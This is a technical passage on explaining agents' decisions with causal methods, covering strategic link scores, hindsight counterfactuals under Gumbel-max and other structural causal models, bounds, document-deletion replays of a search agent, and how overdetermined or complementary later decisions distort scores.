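In the first study, participants watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway. For each clip, they ranked seven explanations by how well they would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Three came from older methods that use rules of thumb, and four from the new causal method. When two explanations used the same kind of information, participants preferred the causal one. For a lane change, an older method's explanation was only that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the car would otherwise have collided with something in two seconds and that the right lane was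 empty.

Participants' preferences also depended on the kind of information an explanation used. They preferred an older method that described the current situation to causal explanations based on rewards or transition probabilities. Causal explanations based on the value of future states, which can describe situations that haven't happened yet, tied for first with causal explanations of the current situation.

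In the second study, half of the participants imagined being passengers with no control over the car, and half imagined being drivers who could take over. They rated how each explanation affected their trust and understanding, and whether it was necessary. The two groups' ratings differed significantly only for explanations based on the value of future states (p = 0.005). Everyone received explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations increased trust.

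Researchers have not yet reported a test of strategic link scores on people. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez used only simulated agents in the experiments they published in 2025. The abstract of the 2026 version, which they wrote with two co-authors, doesn't mention a study with human participants.

A good test of the score would show participants one of the agents in the original maze, with or without its link scores, and ask which way it would go if it knew the door was blocked. Asking what the agent will do next would be a poor test, because the ordinary agent and the collector take the same route. Half of the prediction tasks in Madumal and colleagues' study involved new behaviour, which participants could work out by combining causal chains they had already seen. But the clips for these tasks still came from the ordinary game, in which the agent had all its usual options.

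## Can dependence be measured within one past run?

The strategic link score describes what an agent would plan if it knew in advance that a later decision was unavailable. People often want to know instead whether a finished run would have gone differently if the agent had changed one decision. The answer is a *hindsight counterfactual*. It concerns that particular run, so the run's chance events have to stay as they were.

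A hindsight counterfactual can't replace the link score, because blocking the door in a replay doesn't change whether the agent fetched the key earlier in the run. Replays can only measure how later decisions and outcomes depend on earlier decisions, such as what the agent would have done at the door without the key. The link score measures dependence in the opposite direction.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, distinguish hindsight questions from ordinary what-if questions. A hockey player who passed the puck may ask what would have happened if they had taken a shot. A player who learns from their own experience can answer this what-if question from how often such shots succeed. It becomes a hindsight question if the player also takes into account that the team failed to score after the pass. Success rates alone can't answer the hindsight question,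 however much experience the player has, because the failure may reveal something about that moment, such as how well the goalkeeper was playing.

### A lock that jammed

To answer a hindsight question, researchers use a *structural causal model*, which splits every transition into a fixed rule and a hidden chance event, or noise:

$$S_{t+1}=f(S_t,A_t,U_t).$$

Once the noise U is known, the next state is certain. The calculation has three steps:

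1. Infer which values of the noise could have produced the recorded run.
2. Change the decision.
3. Apply the rule again with the inferred noise.

Suppose the door in the maze has a stiff lock that opens with probability 0.6, or 0.8 if the agent has picked up oil on the way. In the recorded run, the agent had no oil and the lock jammed. A new attempt with oil would succeed with probability 0.8. But the jam suggests that the lock was in a bad state during the recorded run, so the probability that it would have opened with oil in that run should be lower.

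If oil never jams a lock that would have opened without it, we can calculate the answer exactly. The lock then opens with or without oil in 60% of runs, opens only with oil in 20%, and jams either way in 20%. The recorded run is among the 40% in which the lock jams without oil, so the probability that oil would have opened it is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

But oil might also cause jams, for instance by collecting dust. An oiled lock could then open in every run where it would have jammed without oil, but in only two thirds of the others. It would still open in 80% of runs overall, but the hindsight answer would now be 1. More attempts wouldn't show which case is true, because nobody can try the same lock at the same moment both with and without oil.

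### The Gumbel-max model

When a decision can lead to more than two next states, the model needs a more general rule. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed one that many later papers adopted. Each possible next state s receives a score, and the state with the highest score occurs:

$$S_{t+1}=\arg\max_{s}\big\{\log P(s\mid S_t,A_t)+G_{t,s}\big\}.$$

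The noise terms G are independent random numbers from a Gumbel distribution, so each state occurs with the right probability. The counterfactual keeps the same noise and changes only the probabilities.

The record reveals which score was highest but not the noise itself, so a program draws many sets of noise that fit the record. *TACC* (2026) gives formulas for doing this directly. The program first draws the highest score, b. It then draws each of the other scores from a Gumbel distribution cut off at b:

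$$\mu-\log\!\big(e^{-(b-\mu)}-\log V\big),$$

where μ is the log probability of that state and V is a random number between 0 and 1. The table shows two draws for the jammed lock. Both have a highest score of 0.37, but V is 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second.

| | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred noise for "opens" | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| Inferred noise for "jams" | 1.28 | 1.28 |
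| Scores without oil (opens, jams) | −0.06, 0.37 | −1.22, 0.37 |
| Scores with oil (opens, jams) | 0.22, −0.33 | −0.93, −0.33 |
| Result with oil | Opens | Jams |

Without oil, the lock jams in both draws, as it did in the record. With oil, it opens in the first draw only. Over many draws with oil, it opens half the time, which matches the 0.5 calculated above.

### Two models that fit the same data

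Oberst and Sontag use an example with four possible next states to show how much the choice of model matters. The recorded action led to state 2.

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the recorded action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose two models each draw one number between 0 and 1. Each divides this range into intervals, one per state, with lengths equal to the states' probabilities. Model A orders the intervals 1, 2, 3, 4, and Model B orders them 1, 2, 4, 3.

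In both models, the recorded outcome means that the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, numbers from 0 to 0.25 lead to state 2. The next interval includes the whole range from 0.25 to 0.5, so the alternative action would certainly have led to state 3 in Model A and to state 4 in Model B. No experiment can tell the two models apart, because all their transition probabilities are the same.

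Model A's answer is strange because the alternative action makes state 3 less likely and doesn't change the probability of state 2. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers by assuming *counterfactual stability*. Under this assumption, the outcome can change from the recorded state to another state only if the alternative action multiplies the other state's probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the recorded state's. The factor is 1 for state 2, about 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so the outcome would have been state 2 or state 4.

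The Gumbel-max model satisfies this assumption and, in this example, gives state 2 a probability of 0.77 and state 4 a probability of 0.23. But stability also allows Model B, which gives state 4 a probability of 1, so the assumption doesn't determine which model is correct.

Accurate averages don't help either, because a model can predict a policy's average reward perfectly and still be wrong about every individual run. Oberst and Sontag prove that, for every model with the right transition probabilities, averaging the hindsight answers over all runs that could have been recorded gives the ordinary expected reward of the alternative policy. For instance, both accounts of the oil imply that it opens the lock in 80% of runs.

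*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) questions whether there is any hidden noise to hold fixed. It argues that a model without such noise better describes a truly random process, and that counterfactual probabilities then take the same form as ordinary ones. On this view, if the jam was pure chance, the oil would have opened the lock with probability 0.8, as on any other attempt.

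### The best sequence with a few changes

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the best way to improve a recorded run by changing at most k of its actions. They use the Gumbel-max model to calculate the hindsight transition probabilities P̃ at each step, then plan backwards from the end. If r steps and c permitted changes remain, the best achievable reward from state s is

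$$h(s,r,c)=\max\Big\{R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c),\ \max_{b\neq a}\Big[R(s,b)+\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,b)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Big]\Big\},$$

where a is the recorded action at that step. Keeping it costs nothing, and choosing any other action b uses up one change. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of actions, the length of the run, k and the square of the number of states.

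Comparing different values of k can reveal changes that help only when made together. In the two-state example, an agent that took A₁ twice could have earned more under equal rewards by changing either action, but under delayed rewards it would have had to change both. The comparison shows what the actions achieve but doesn't explain why the agent chose them.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to records of 73 people who each attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression in a clinical trial. The state was the patient's symptom severity on a five-level scale, and the action was the session's theme, one of 11. Changing the themes of up to three sessions improved the expected outcome by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients, so the therapists' choices were close to the best the model could find.

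For one patient, the improvement was 9.5%. The method mostly replaced sessions on cognitive restructuring with ones on behavioural activation, especially around the time the patient's symptoms began to worsen. A clinical psychologist involved in the trial considered this sensible, because restructuring techniques are hard to use when symptoms are severe.

The result depends on the Gumbel-max assumption, which Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge is crucial, and on transition probabilities that they estimated from the same 73 patients and treated as exact. The therapists may also have chosen themes for reasons that the severity score doesn't capture. Schulte and Poupart describe the same problem for a coach who learns from an athlete's games without knowing when the athlete was injured. An injury affects both whether the athlete shoots and whether the shot succeeds, so the coach may misjudge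 the effect of shooting.

Counting changed actions can also be a poor measure of how far two runs differ. In *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) point out that the alternative run may reach states where repeating the recorded action makes no sense. Suppose the maze agent took the winding path, and we change only its turn at the fork. It will repeat the winding path's moves on its way to the key and run into walls. Correcting those moves takes many more changes, even though a person might describe the whole difference as one decision.

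### Splitting the effect of one action

An earlier action can affect the outcome by changing the environment or by changing what people and programs decide later. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these two effects. In one example, an AI system recommends treatments for a simulated patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. At step 10 the clinician accepts mechanical ventilation, and the treatment later fails. If the clinician had given vasopressors instead, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 0.82.

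| Action at step 10 | Later actions | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | As recorded | 0 |
| As recorded | Those that would have followed the override | 0.37 |
| Override | Those that would have followed the override | 0.82 |

In the middle row, the clinician and the AI act later as if the override had happened, although it didn't. This isolates the part of the effect that passes through later decisions, which is about 46% of the total. The other 54% passes through the patient's condition.

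The researchers then use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly, to split the first part between the AI and the clinician. The AI's later actions account for about 27% of the total effect and the clinician's for about 19%. A clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses might deserve only 73% of the blame.

Shapley values are useful here because the individual effects often don't sum to the joint effect. The researchers examined 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments, each of which would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. The sum of the AI's and the clinician's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%.

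The same problem affects the split between later decisions and the environment, and is most serious when decisions depend on one another. Suppose an agent in the two-state example takes A₁ whenever it is in S₁ and A₂ whenever it is in S₂. It starts in S₁, takes A₁ twice and earns 2. If we force it to take A₂ first, it moves to S₂, takes A₂ again and earns 3 in total.

Under equal rewards, changing either action alone adds 0.5, and the two parts add up to the full gain of 1. Under delayed rewards, changing either action alone loses 0.5. Triantafyllou and colleagues' formula changes the later action first, so it attributes −0.5 to the later decision and +1.5 to the environment. Changing the earlier action first would attribute −0.5 to the environment and +1.5 to the later decision. Neither split describes the situation well, because the gain comes from combining the two actions.

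A decision can also matter without receiving any credit. In a grid world, a language model told two agents which objects to fetch and where to deliver them. When the researchers forced one agent to pick up a different object, the language model sent it to a different destination. The method gave the language model no credit for this, because only the two agents act directly on the environment.

To get a single answer, the researchers assume *noise monotonicity*, meaning that each outcome moves in one direction along a fixed order as its noise increases. Models A and B both satisfy this condition, but under different orders, so the order the researcher chooses can determine the result.

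### When the record stops mattering

The further an alternative run departs from the recorded one, the less information the record provides about it. Kazemi and colleagues identify when the record provides none in a Gumbel-max model. A recorded transition gives information only about states that could have followed the recorded decision. If the alternative decision at that step can't lead to any of those states, its hindsight probabilities are the same as its ordinary ones. The calculation is then an ordinary prediction, although it may still look like an analysis of that particular run.

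Kazemi and colleagues therefore restrict the alternatives. From every state, an alternative run must be able to reach, within a set number of steps, a point where the record matters again. An algorithm removes the states and actions that break this rule, and the researcher looks for the best remaining policy. A longer limit leaves more room for improvement but lets the alternative move further from the record.

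They tested this in three environments:

- In a 4-by-4 grid world, the recorded agent had entered a dangerous cell at step 3. With a limit of six steps or fewer, no alternative did better. With seven, the agent could reach the goal.
- In a simulated epidemic, one person was infected at the start and nobody received a vaccine. Vaccinating that person immediately would have stopped the epidemic, but the method found this only when the researchers dropped the restriction.
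- For a simulated sepsis patient who had neither died nor gone home by the end, a limit of three steps was enough to find the best policy. Improving on a catastrophic run required a much longer limit.

However, the record loses its influence this way only because the Gumbel-max model gives each next state its own independent noise. In reality, one chance event can affect several states. If frost jammed the lock, it may also have made the winding path icy, so the jam would be evidence about a route that never passes the door.

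### Bounds instead of a single model

Since the data can't identify the right model, some researchers calculate the range of answers that the suitable models give. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) derive formulas for the lowest and highest hindsight probability of each transition. Earlier methods had to solve an optimisation problem that grows exponentially with the size of the environment.

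Without further assumptions, the range is often too wide to be useful. Lally and colleagues therefore assume counterfactual stability and add a condition called *counterfactual monotonicity*. Under the alternative action, the recorded outcome must be at least as likely in hindsight as it ordinarily is, and any outcome that was possible but didn't occur must be no more likely than it ordinarily is. The table shows the results of their formulas for Oberst and Sontag's example.

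| State after the alternative action | Model A | Model B | Gumbel-max | Range, no assumptions | Range, both assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

The Gumbel-max answer lies within the narrower range here, but not in every case. Lally and colleagues give an example in which the Gumbel-max model raises the probability of a state from 0.60 to 0.65, even though the recorded action could have led to that state but didn't.

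The ranges are more informative in some environments than in others. In a grid world where moves usually succeed, they were 0.08 wide on average, even with both assumptions. In a noisier version of the same grid, they were 0.55 wide on average.

The researchers also used the ranges to plan for the worst case. In the sepsis simulation, their policies had an average worst-case value of 1,660, compared with −85 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model. This comparison favours their method, which is designed to maximise worst-case value, but it does show how badly a policy based on a single model can do if that model is wrong.

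Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, also allow for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. They look for the fewest action changes that would have reached a target reward on average, whichever model is right. In one grid-world run, the agent ended up in a fire. Changing one action avoided the fire in most cases, but the agent then never reached the goal. With two changes, it reached the goal in over 60% of the alternative runs. In several environments, the Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were needed.

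More data narrows these ranges only up to a point. In one test, the true expected reward was 333. With 10,000 recorded runs, the average bounds were 183 and 398, and with a million, they were 241 and 389. Even with exact transition probabilities, the range would be 249 to 387, because the causal model would still be uncertain. Tsirtsis and colleagues' therapy study had only 73 runs.

### Deleting a document and replaying a search agent

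Researchers can replay a software agent directly, without a model of its environment. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, did this with a language model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. They deleted the documents the agent had read one at a time, each time keeping everything before the deleted document unchanged and letting the agent continue from there.

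One question was which political party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. The first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent used her name in its next search and found the answer. The passage was useless on its own, but the agent needed it to choose its next search.

To find out how common this is, the researchers combined three measures into one score: how much the deletion worsened the final answer, how much it worsened the next search, and how many extra searches the agent needed. They compared this score with how much each document, on its own, helped a separate language model answer the question. Across 23,322 deletions, the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.026. The researchers classified 35.7% of the documents as "bridge" documents, which helped the agent but not that model.

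The dependence here runs forwards, from a document to the agent's next search and its answer. The equivalent in the maze would be taking the key away and watching what the agent does next. A link score would instead require telling the agent before its first search that it can't look up anyone's party, then checking whether it still searches for the governor's name.

Replay noise makes the share of bridge documents hard to interpret. The researchers turned off random sampling and used identical hardware, but they acknowledge that a language model may still respond differently to the same input. They expect this to affect individual scores but not the overall results. But random differences would put some useless documents above the point of no effect and others below it. Since only 3.3% of the documents helped the separate reader, nearly all those above it would count as bridge documents.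 The noise would also push the correlation towards 0.

The median deletion changed none of the three measures, which suggests that many replays were stable. The average score was 1.391, slightly below the 1.4 that represents no effect, so helpful and harmful deletions roughly balanced out. Some documents may have distracted the agent, but noise would produce a similar balance. Replaying the same runs with nothing deleted would show how much of the variation is noise.

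If an agent samples its words at random, a researcher can save the random numbers and reuse them. Unlike in studies of patients, the researcher doesn't have to assume a rule that turns noise into outcomes, because the rule is part of the software. If the software uses the Gumbel-max rule, the Gumbel-max answer is correct for the model's own choices. If the software divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, as Models A and B do, the answer depends on the order in which the software lists the possible words.

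## When does removing a later decision give a misleading score?

A link score can be 0 even when the agent made the earlier decision only for what came after it. This happens when the earlier decision makes several rewarding options possible and any one of them would justify it. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that if an agent does A to enable either B or C, ruling out only one of them doesn't reveal the full relationship. They don't pursue the point in their 2025 paper, so the planning examples and calculations below are new.

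Suppose a set-up action has a reward of −0.5 and lets the agent take either B or C, each with a reward of 3. Without the set-up, the agent earns 1. An optimal planner chooses the set-up because it leads to a total of 2.5. If B is unavailable, the agent takes C and still earns 2.5, so the score from the set-up to B is 0. The score from the set-up to C is 0 for the same reason. If both are unavailable, the set-up leads to a total of −0.5, so the planner drops it, and the score for B and C together is 1.

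Using a soft-optimal planner barely helps. If the agent can also stop after the set-up without taking anything, it makes the set-up with probability 0.90 at a temperature of 1. Removing B lowers this probability to 0.82, and removing both B and C lowers it to 0.18. The score for removing B alone is therefore 0.08, which is no larger than the score for a planner that ignores reward, where removing B lowers the share of routes that include the set-up from 3/4 to 2/3.

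Scoring every pair of decisions on the agent's route doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent takes B, C isn't on the route, so it doesn't get tested. The set-up then appears worthwhile by itself, with no link to anything that follows.

### Two sufficient reasons

In the theory of causation, an effect is *overdetermined* when it has several causes that are each enough to produce it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a forest fire that breaks out after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes. Either would have started the fire, so removing only one of them would not have prevented it.

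Halpern and Pearl's account has three versions. The original and updated versions let us test one cause with the other removed, as with the key that fits two doors, so the match and the lightning are each a cause. Halpern's modified version lets us hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. Since lightning did strike, we can't remove it while we test the match. The cause is then the match and the lightning together, and each is only part of it.

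Both approaches have an equivalent for link scores. We can forbid C first and then measure how much the set-up depends on B, as in the older versions, or forbid B and C at once, as in the modified version. Either way, the score in the example is 1.

The modified version also suggests how to find out which pay-off the agent was actually aiming for. In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Under the modified version, only Suzy's throw is a cause. It counts as one because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the bottle survives without her throw.

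Similarly, suppose B earns slightly more than C, so the agent plans to take B and keeps C only as a fallback. Forbidding C doesn't change an optimal agent's original plan, because the agent wasn't going to use it. With C forbidden, the score from the set-up to B is 1. The ordinary score of 0 is still correct, but it measures something different, namely whether the agent would have made the set-up without B.

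The result depends on which facts the model includes. In *Responsibility and blame*, for example, Suzy's throw has a responsibility of 1/2 in a model that records only who threw, but 1 in a model that also records whose rock hit.

### Later steps that are all needed

The opposite problem arises when a reward requires several steps. Suppose the agent gets the reward of 3 only if it takes both B and C after the set-up. Removing either one makes the set-up useless, so B and C each score 1. Their joint score is also 1, because the probability of the set-up can't fall by more than 1. The single scores add up to 2, so we can't read them as shares of the agent's reason for the set-up.

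We also can't combine scores along a chain of decisions. If one decision depends on a second, and the second depends on a third, the first doesn't necessarily depend on the third. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the general problem with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The hiker survived because they ducked, and they ducked because of the boulder, but the boulder isn't why they survived.

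The same can happen with link scores. Suppose a key works only once, on either a door or a small chest. The door and the winding path both lead to a bridge that the agent has to cross to reach the target.

| Route | Value with the bridge | Value without the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Key, then door | 3 | 0 |
| Key, then chest | 1 | 1 |
| Winding path | 2 | 0 |

Without the door, the key is worth only 1 and the agent takes the winding path, so the score from the key to the door is 1. Without the bridge, an agent that holds the key opens the chest, so the score from the door to the bridge is also 1. But the score from the key to the bridge is 0, because removing the bridge also makes the winding path useless, so the agent still fetches the key, now to open the chest.

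A researcher can detect this by checking whether the constraint lowers the value of the alternative to the set-up. Here, the value of the winding path falls from 2 to 0. The new plan also shows that the agent uses the key for something else.

### Scores for sets of decisions

Extending the score to a set of pay-off decisions P is simple. The planner has to know that every decision in the set is unavailable:

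$$\text{score}\big[(s,a)\to P\big]=\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_P(a\mid s),\qquad \pi(\tilde a\mid\tilde s)=0\ \text{ for every } (\tilde s,\tilde a)\in P.$$

The difficulty is that n later decisions form 2ⁿ − 1 sets to test. The first decision on a 14-step route is followed by 13 others, which form 78 pairs and 8,191 sets in total. These counts leave out fallbacks that aren't on the route. The 10-by-10 maze with one key has 800 decisions, which form 319,600 pairs.

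Listing all causes takes a lot of computation in general. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first algorithm that provably finds every cause under Halpern's modified definition. It works backwards from the outcome that didn't happen, which avoids trying alternative values one by one. The computation required still grows exponentially in the worst case, and the paper's tests show the algorithm is practical for models with up to 15 variables.

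For link scores, the researcher can use the planner to find which later decisions to remove together. The researcher forbids B, plans again and checks what the agent now uses the set-up for. If the answer is C, the researcher forbids C as well, and continues until the agent drops the set-up. In the example, this takes two constrained plans. The researcher then restores each forbidden decision in turn to check whether any of them don't matter.

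This search works best if the agent can reach the candidate pay-offs only through the set-up, because forbidding more pay-offs can then only make the set-up less attractive. If other routes need the same decisions, as with the bridge, forbidding more decisions may lead the agent to choose the set-up again.

### Removing one decision and restoring one

Researchers who study neural networks face a similar problem when they switch off one component at a time. Mueller argues that this systematically misses components that can replace one another, and that testing every combination isn't feasible. But Mueller also notes that the effects of components usually add up, so each one still makes a measurable difference. An optimal planner is more prone to the problem because it takes the best route, and a second route of equal value adds nothing.

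In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine two tests. One disrupts a single connection in a working network, and the other restores a single connection in a disrupted network. The first identifies connections that are all needed but can miss those that can replace one another, while the second does the reverse. Using both tests on the language model GPT-2 small, they found that interchangeable connections mostly carried out the same function.

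The same idea works for link scores. After the usual removals, the researcher forbids all candidate pay-offs, then restores them one at a time. A pay-off's *restoration score* is how much the probability of the set-up rises when that single pay-off is allowed again.

| Role of the later decision | Link score | Restoration score |
|---|---|---|
| The only pay-off | 1 | 1 |
| One of two pay-offs, either of which is enough | 0 | 1 |
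| One of two steps that are both needed | 1 | 0 |
| Irrelevant to the set-up | 0 | 0 |

For 13 candidates, the two tests take 28 plans, while testing every combination would take 8,192. But the two tests can miss a decision that needs another decision and also has a substitute. Suppose the set-up pays off only if the agent can take D and also either B or C. Removing B changes nothing because C is still available, and restoring B alone changes nothing because D is missing. Both scores for B are 0, although B and D together are enough to justify the set-up. Restoring pairs of decisions would reveal this.

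### Can one number summarise the combinations?

Shapley values average what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could be included. B and C each receive 1/2 whether either alone is enough to justify the set-up or both are needed, so Shapley values don't distinguish the two cases.

An interaction measure can. Let p(T) be the probability of the set-up when T is the set of pay-offs that remain available. The interaction between B and C is

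$$p(\{B,C\})-p(\{B\})-p(\{C\})+p(\varnothing).$$

For an optimal planner, this value is −1 if either reward alone is enough and +1 if both are needed. Economists would call B and C *substitutes* in the first case and *complements* in the second.

If there are other pay-offs, the interaction depends on which of them are available, so a summary has to average over the possible combinations. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) propose an average whose terms add up to the total effect, which for link scores is the joint score of all the pay-offs. When the index covers single decisions and pairs, its terms for single decisions are the restoration scores.

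In the example that needs D and either B or C, the terms for single decisions are all 0. The index is 2/3 for B and D, 2/3 for C and D, and −1/3 for B and C. These numbers add up to 1, and their signs correctly show that B and C can replace each other but each needs D.

The Shapley interaction index, an older measure, doesn't generally add up to the total once it includes pairs, as *Faith-Shap* (2022) also points out. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that it can mislead when an outcome needs a majority. Suppose a set-up succeeds if any two of three later decisions are available. Any two of them are complements if the third is missing and substitutes if it is available. The older index averages these cases to 0 for every pair, while the newer one gives 1/3. A reader can't tell from either number that any two of the three decisions are enough.

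Calculating either index exactly requires a plan for every combination. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest sampling random orders, or selecting a few influential features first and calculating interactions only among those. With link scores, selecting only the pay-offs with high single scores would discard the substitutes that the index is supposed to find.

### A preparation that serves two shortcuts

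Substitutes can also make advice unsafe. In the Shortcuts environments, suppose one shortcut needs preparations P1 and P2, and a later one needs P1 and P3. Each preparation lowers the total reward by 0.1, and taking each shortcut instead of walking raises it by 0.4. The best advice is to make all three preparations.

| Preparations made | Gain over walking |
|---|---|
| P1 only | −0.1 |
| P1 and P2, or P1 and P3 | 0.2 |
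| P2 and P3 | −0.2 |
| All three | 0.5 |

At a low temperature, the planner starts with each of the three preparations with probability 1/3. If P2 is unavailable, P1 is still useful together with P3, and the planner starts with P1 half the time and P3 half the time. The score from P1 to P2 is therefore 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, as is the score from P1 to P3. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's grouping algorithm finds no positive link and returns P1 on its own, although P1 alone only loses 0.1. It correctly groups P2 with P1 and P3 with P1, since P2 and P3 are each useless without P1.

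This doesn't contradict the finding that grouped advice was safe in the experiment. The worst cases were averaged over 100 random environments, and that average can be positive even if a few environments contain a harmful group.

The joint score from P1 to P2 and P3 is 1/3, so adding it would reveal the dependence. But putting all three preparations in one group would be too cautious, because P1 needs only one of the others. The accurate advice is to make P1 only together with P2 or P3, which a single fixed group can't represent.

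The adviser can avoid this problem by forbidding every recommendation outside a group and planning again before offering the group. If the new plan doesn't include every recommendation in the group, the group isn't safe to offer on its own. P1 fails this check, so the adviser can stop offering it alone and keep the pairs P1 with P2 and P1 with P3, which both pass. The check takes at most one extra plan per group and, like the original method, requires no data about the person.

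### Interchangeable orders and ties

The score of −1/6 from P1 to P2 is misleading in another way, because it suggests that the two preparations conflict when they work together. It is negative because it depends only on which preparation comes first, and removing P2 divides its probability among the remaining preparations, including P1.

More interchangeable preparations also lower the cap on a score, from 0.2 with five to 0.1 with ten. With ten, a researcher who kept Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's threshold of 0.1 would find no links. Dividing the score by the original probability removes this cap but doesn't correct the sign.

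A better remedy is to measure the probability that the agent makes the set-up decision at some point in the run. For P1, this probability is 1 with or without P2, so the score is 0. If P2 and P3 are both unavailable, the probability falls to 0 and the joint score is 1. This measure also helps in open rooms. An agent that must move three cells right and three cells down has 20 equally short routes, so many of its individual moves have low probabilities even if it always picks up the key.

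The joint score changes abruptly around a tie between the set-up and its alternative. In the example with B and C, suppose the agent can earn 2.5 with or without the set-up. If the planner breaks ties evenly, it makes the set-up half the time and the joint score is 0.5. The score would be 1 if the alternative earned 2.49, and 0 if it earned 2.51, because the agent would then never make the set-up.

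To detect a near-tie, the researcher can report the margin by which the set-up is better than its best alternative, before and after the constraint. This margin also reveals some dependence that the score misses. If B earns 3, C earns 2 and the alternative again earns 1, removing B reduces the margin from 1.5 to 0.5, although the score stays at 0. For a soft-optimal planner, the margin equals the temperature times the logarithm of the ratio between the two actions' probabilities, so the researcher can track changes in it without knowing the reward. The margin can't replace joint tests, because if B and C earn the same, removing only one of them doesn't change an optimal planner's margin.

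### Which states count as the same decision?

A more detailed description of the state divides one decision into several. Suppose the state in the maze includes the number of steps so far. If the researcher forbids the agent to go through the door at one particular step, the agent can wait one step and then go through, arriving after 15 steps instead of 14. That is still better than the 20 steps of the winding path, so the agent fetches the key and the score is 0. If the researcher forbids going through the door at every step, the score is 1.

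Hüyük and Doshi-Velez avoided a similar problem by ignoring which keys the agent held when they ruled out a move. But merging states in this way can also give a misleading score. Suppose the agent crosses the same cell in the same direction twice, first on its way to the key and again on its way to the door. Forbidding this move regardless of keys also blocks this route to the key. The agent may then stop fetching the key because it is harder to reach, and the score would wrongly include this as dependence on the later crossing.

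The researcher can prevent this by forbidding the move only in states that can occur after the set-up. In the loop, these are all the states where the agent holds the key, regardless of what else it holds or how many steps it has taken. The researcher can also check that, under the constraint, the agent can still take the same route to the set-up and receive at least as much reward along it as before.

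### How much should the constraint forbid?

When an action is continuous, nearby values are near-perfect substitutes for one another, so the constraint has to rule out a whole range of values. Dividing the action into steps doesn't remove the problem. In their optimal routing example, Hüyük and Doshi-Velez divided the share of traffic into 100 steps, so a planner that can't choose one share can usually choose another that differs by only about 0.01.

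A score for one region doesn't show how strong the dependence is. Suppose a set-up reduces the agent's reward by 0.5 but leads to a later reward of 3 if the agent can send a share of 0.6 along a road. The later reward falls by 0.5 for every 0.1 below that share. Without the set-up, the agent gets a reward of 1.

| Highest share allowed | Pay-off | Total with the set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
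| 0.6 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The score changes at a limit of 0.3, where both options earn 1. Reporting this turning point is more informative than giving the score for one limit, because it shows that the set-up is worthwhile as long as the road can take half of the planned share. With a soft-optimal planner, the score changes gradually, and the researcher can plot it against the limit.

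In mazes, enlarging the forbidden region can keep the agent from using a substitute. If a wall has two doors side by side, forbidding both tests whether the agent fetched the key to get through the wall. But if the region also includes part of the winding path, that alternative becomes worse, and the agent might keep fetching the key for that reason.

### Constraints that leave no way to the target

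Some decisions are unavoidable, such as crossing a bridge that lies on every route to the goal. If the researcher forbids the crossing, a soft-optimal agent moves almost at random. With four possible moves in each cell, an earlier decision that used to be certain now has a probability of about 1/4. Its score for dependence on the crossing is therefore about 0.75, whether or not it was related to the crossing.

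Hüyük and Doshi-Velez designed their mazes to stay solvable. In environments not designed this way, a researcher can check whether the target is still reachable before calculating a score. If nearly all earlier decisions in a column of the results have the same high score, those scores may be misleading.

A researcher who still wants a score for an unavoidable decision can replace the ban with a large but finite penalty. Suppose the penalty for crossing the bridge is 30 extra steps. The route with the key then takes 44 steps and the winding path takes 50, so the agent still fetches the key and the score towards the bridge is 0. This is correct because the agent needs the bridge on either route. If the penalty is on the door instead, the route with the key takes 44 steps and the winding path takes 20, so the agent leaves the key behind and the score towards the door is 1.

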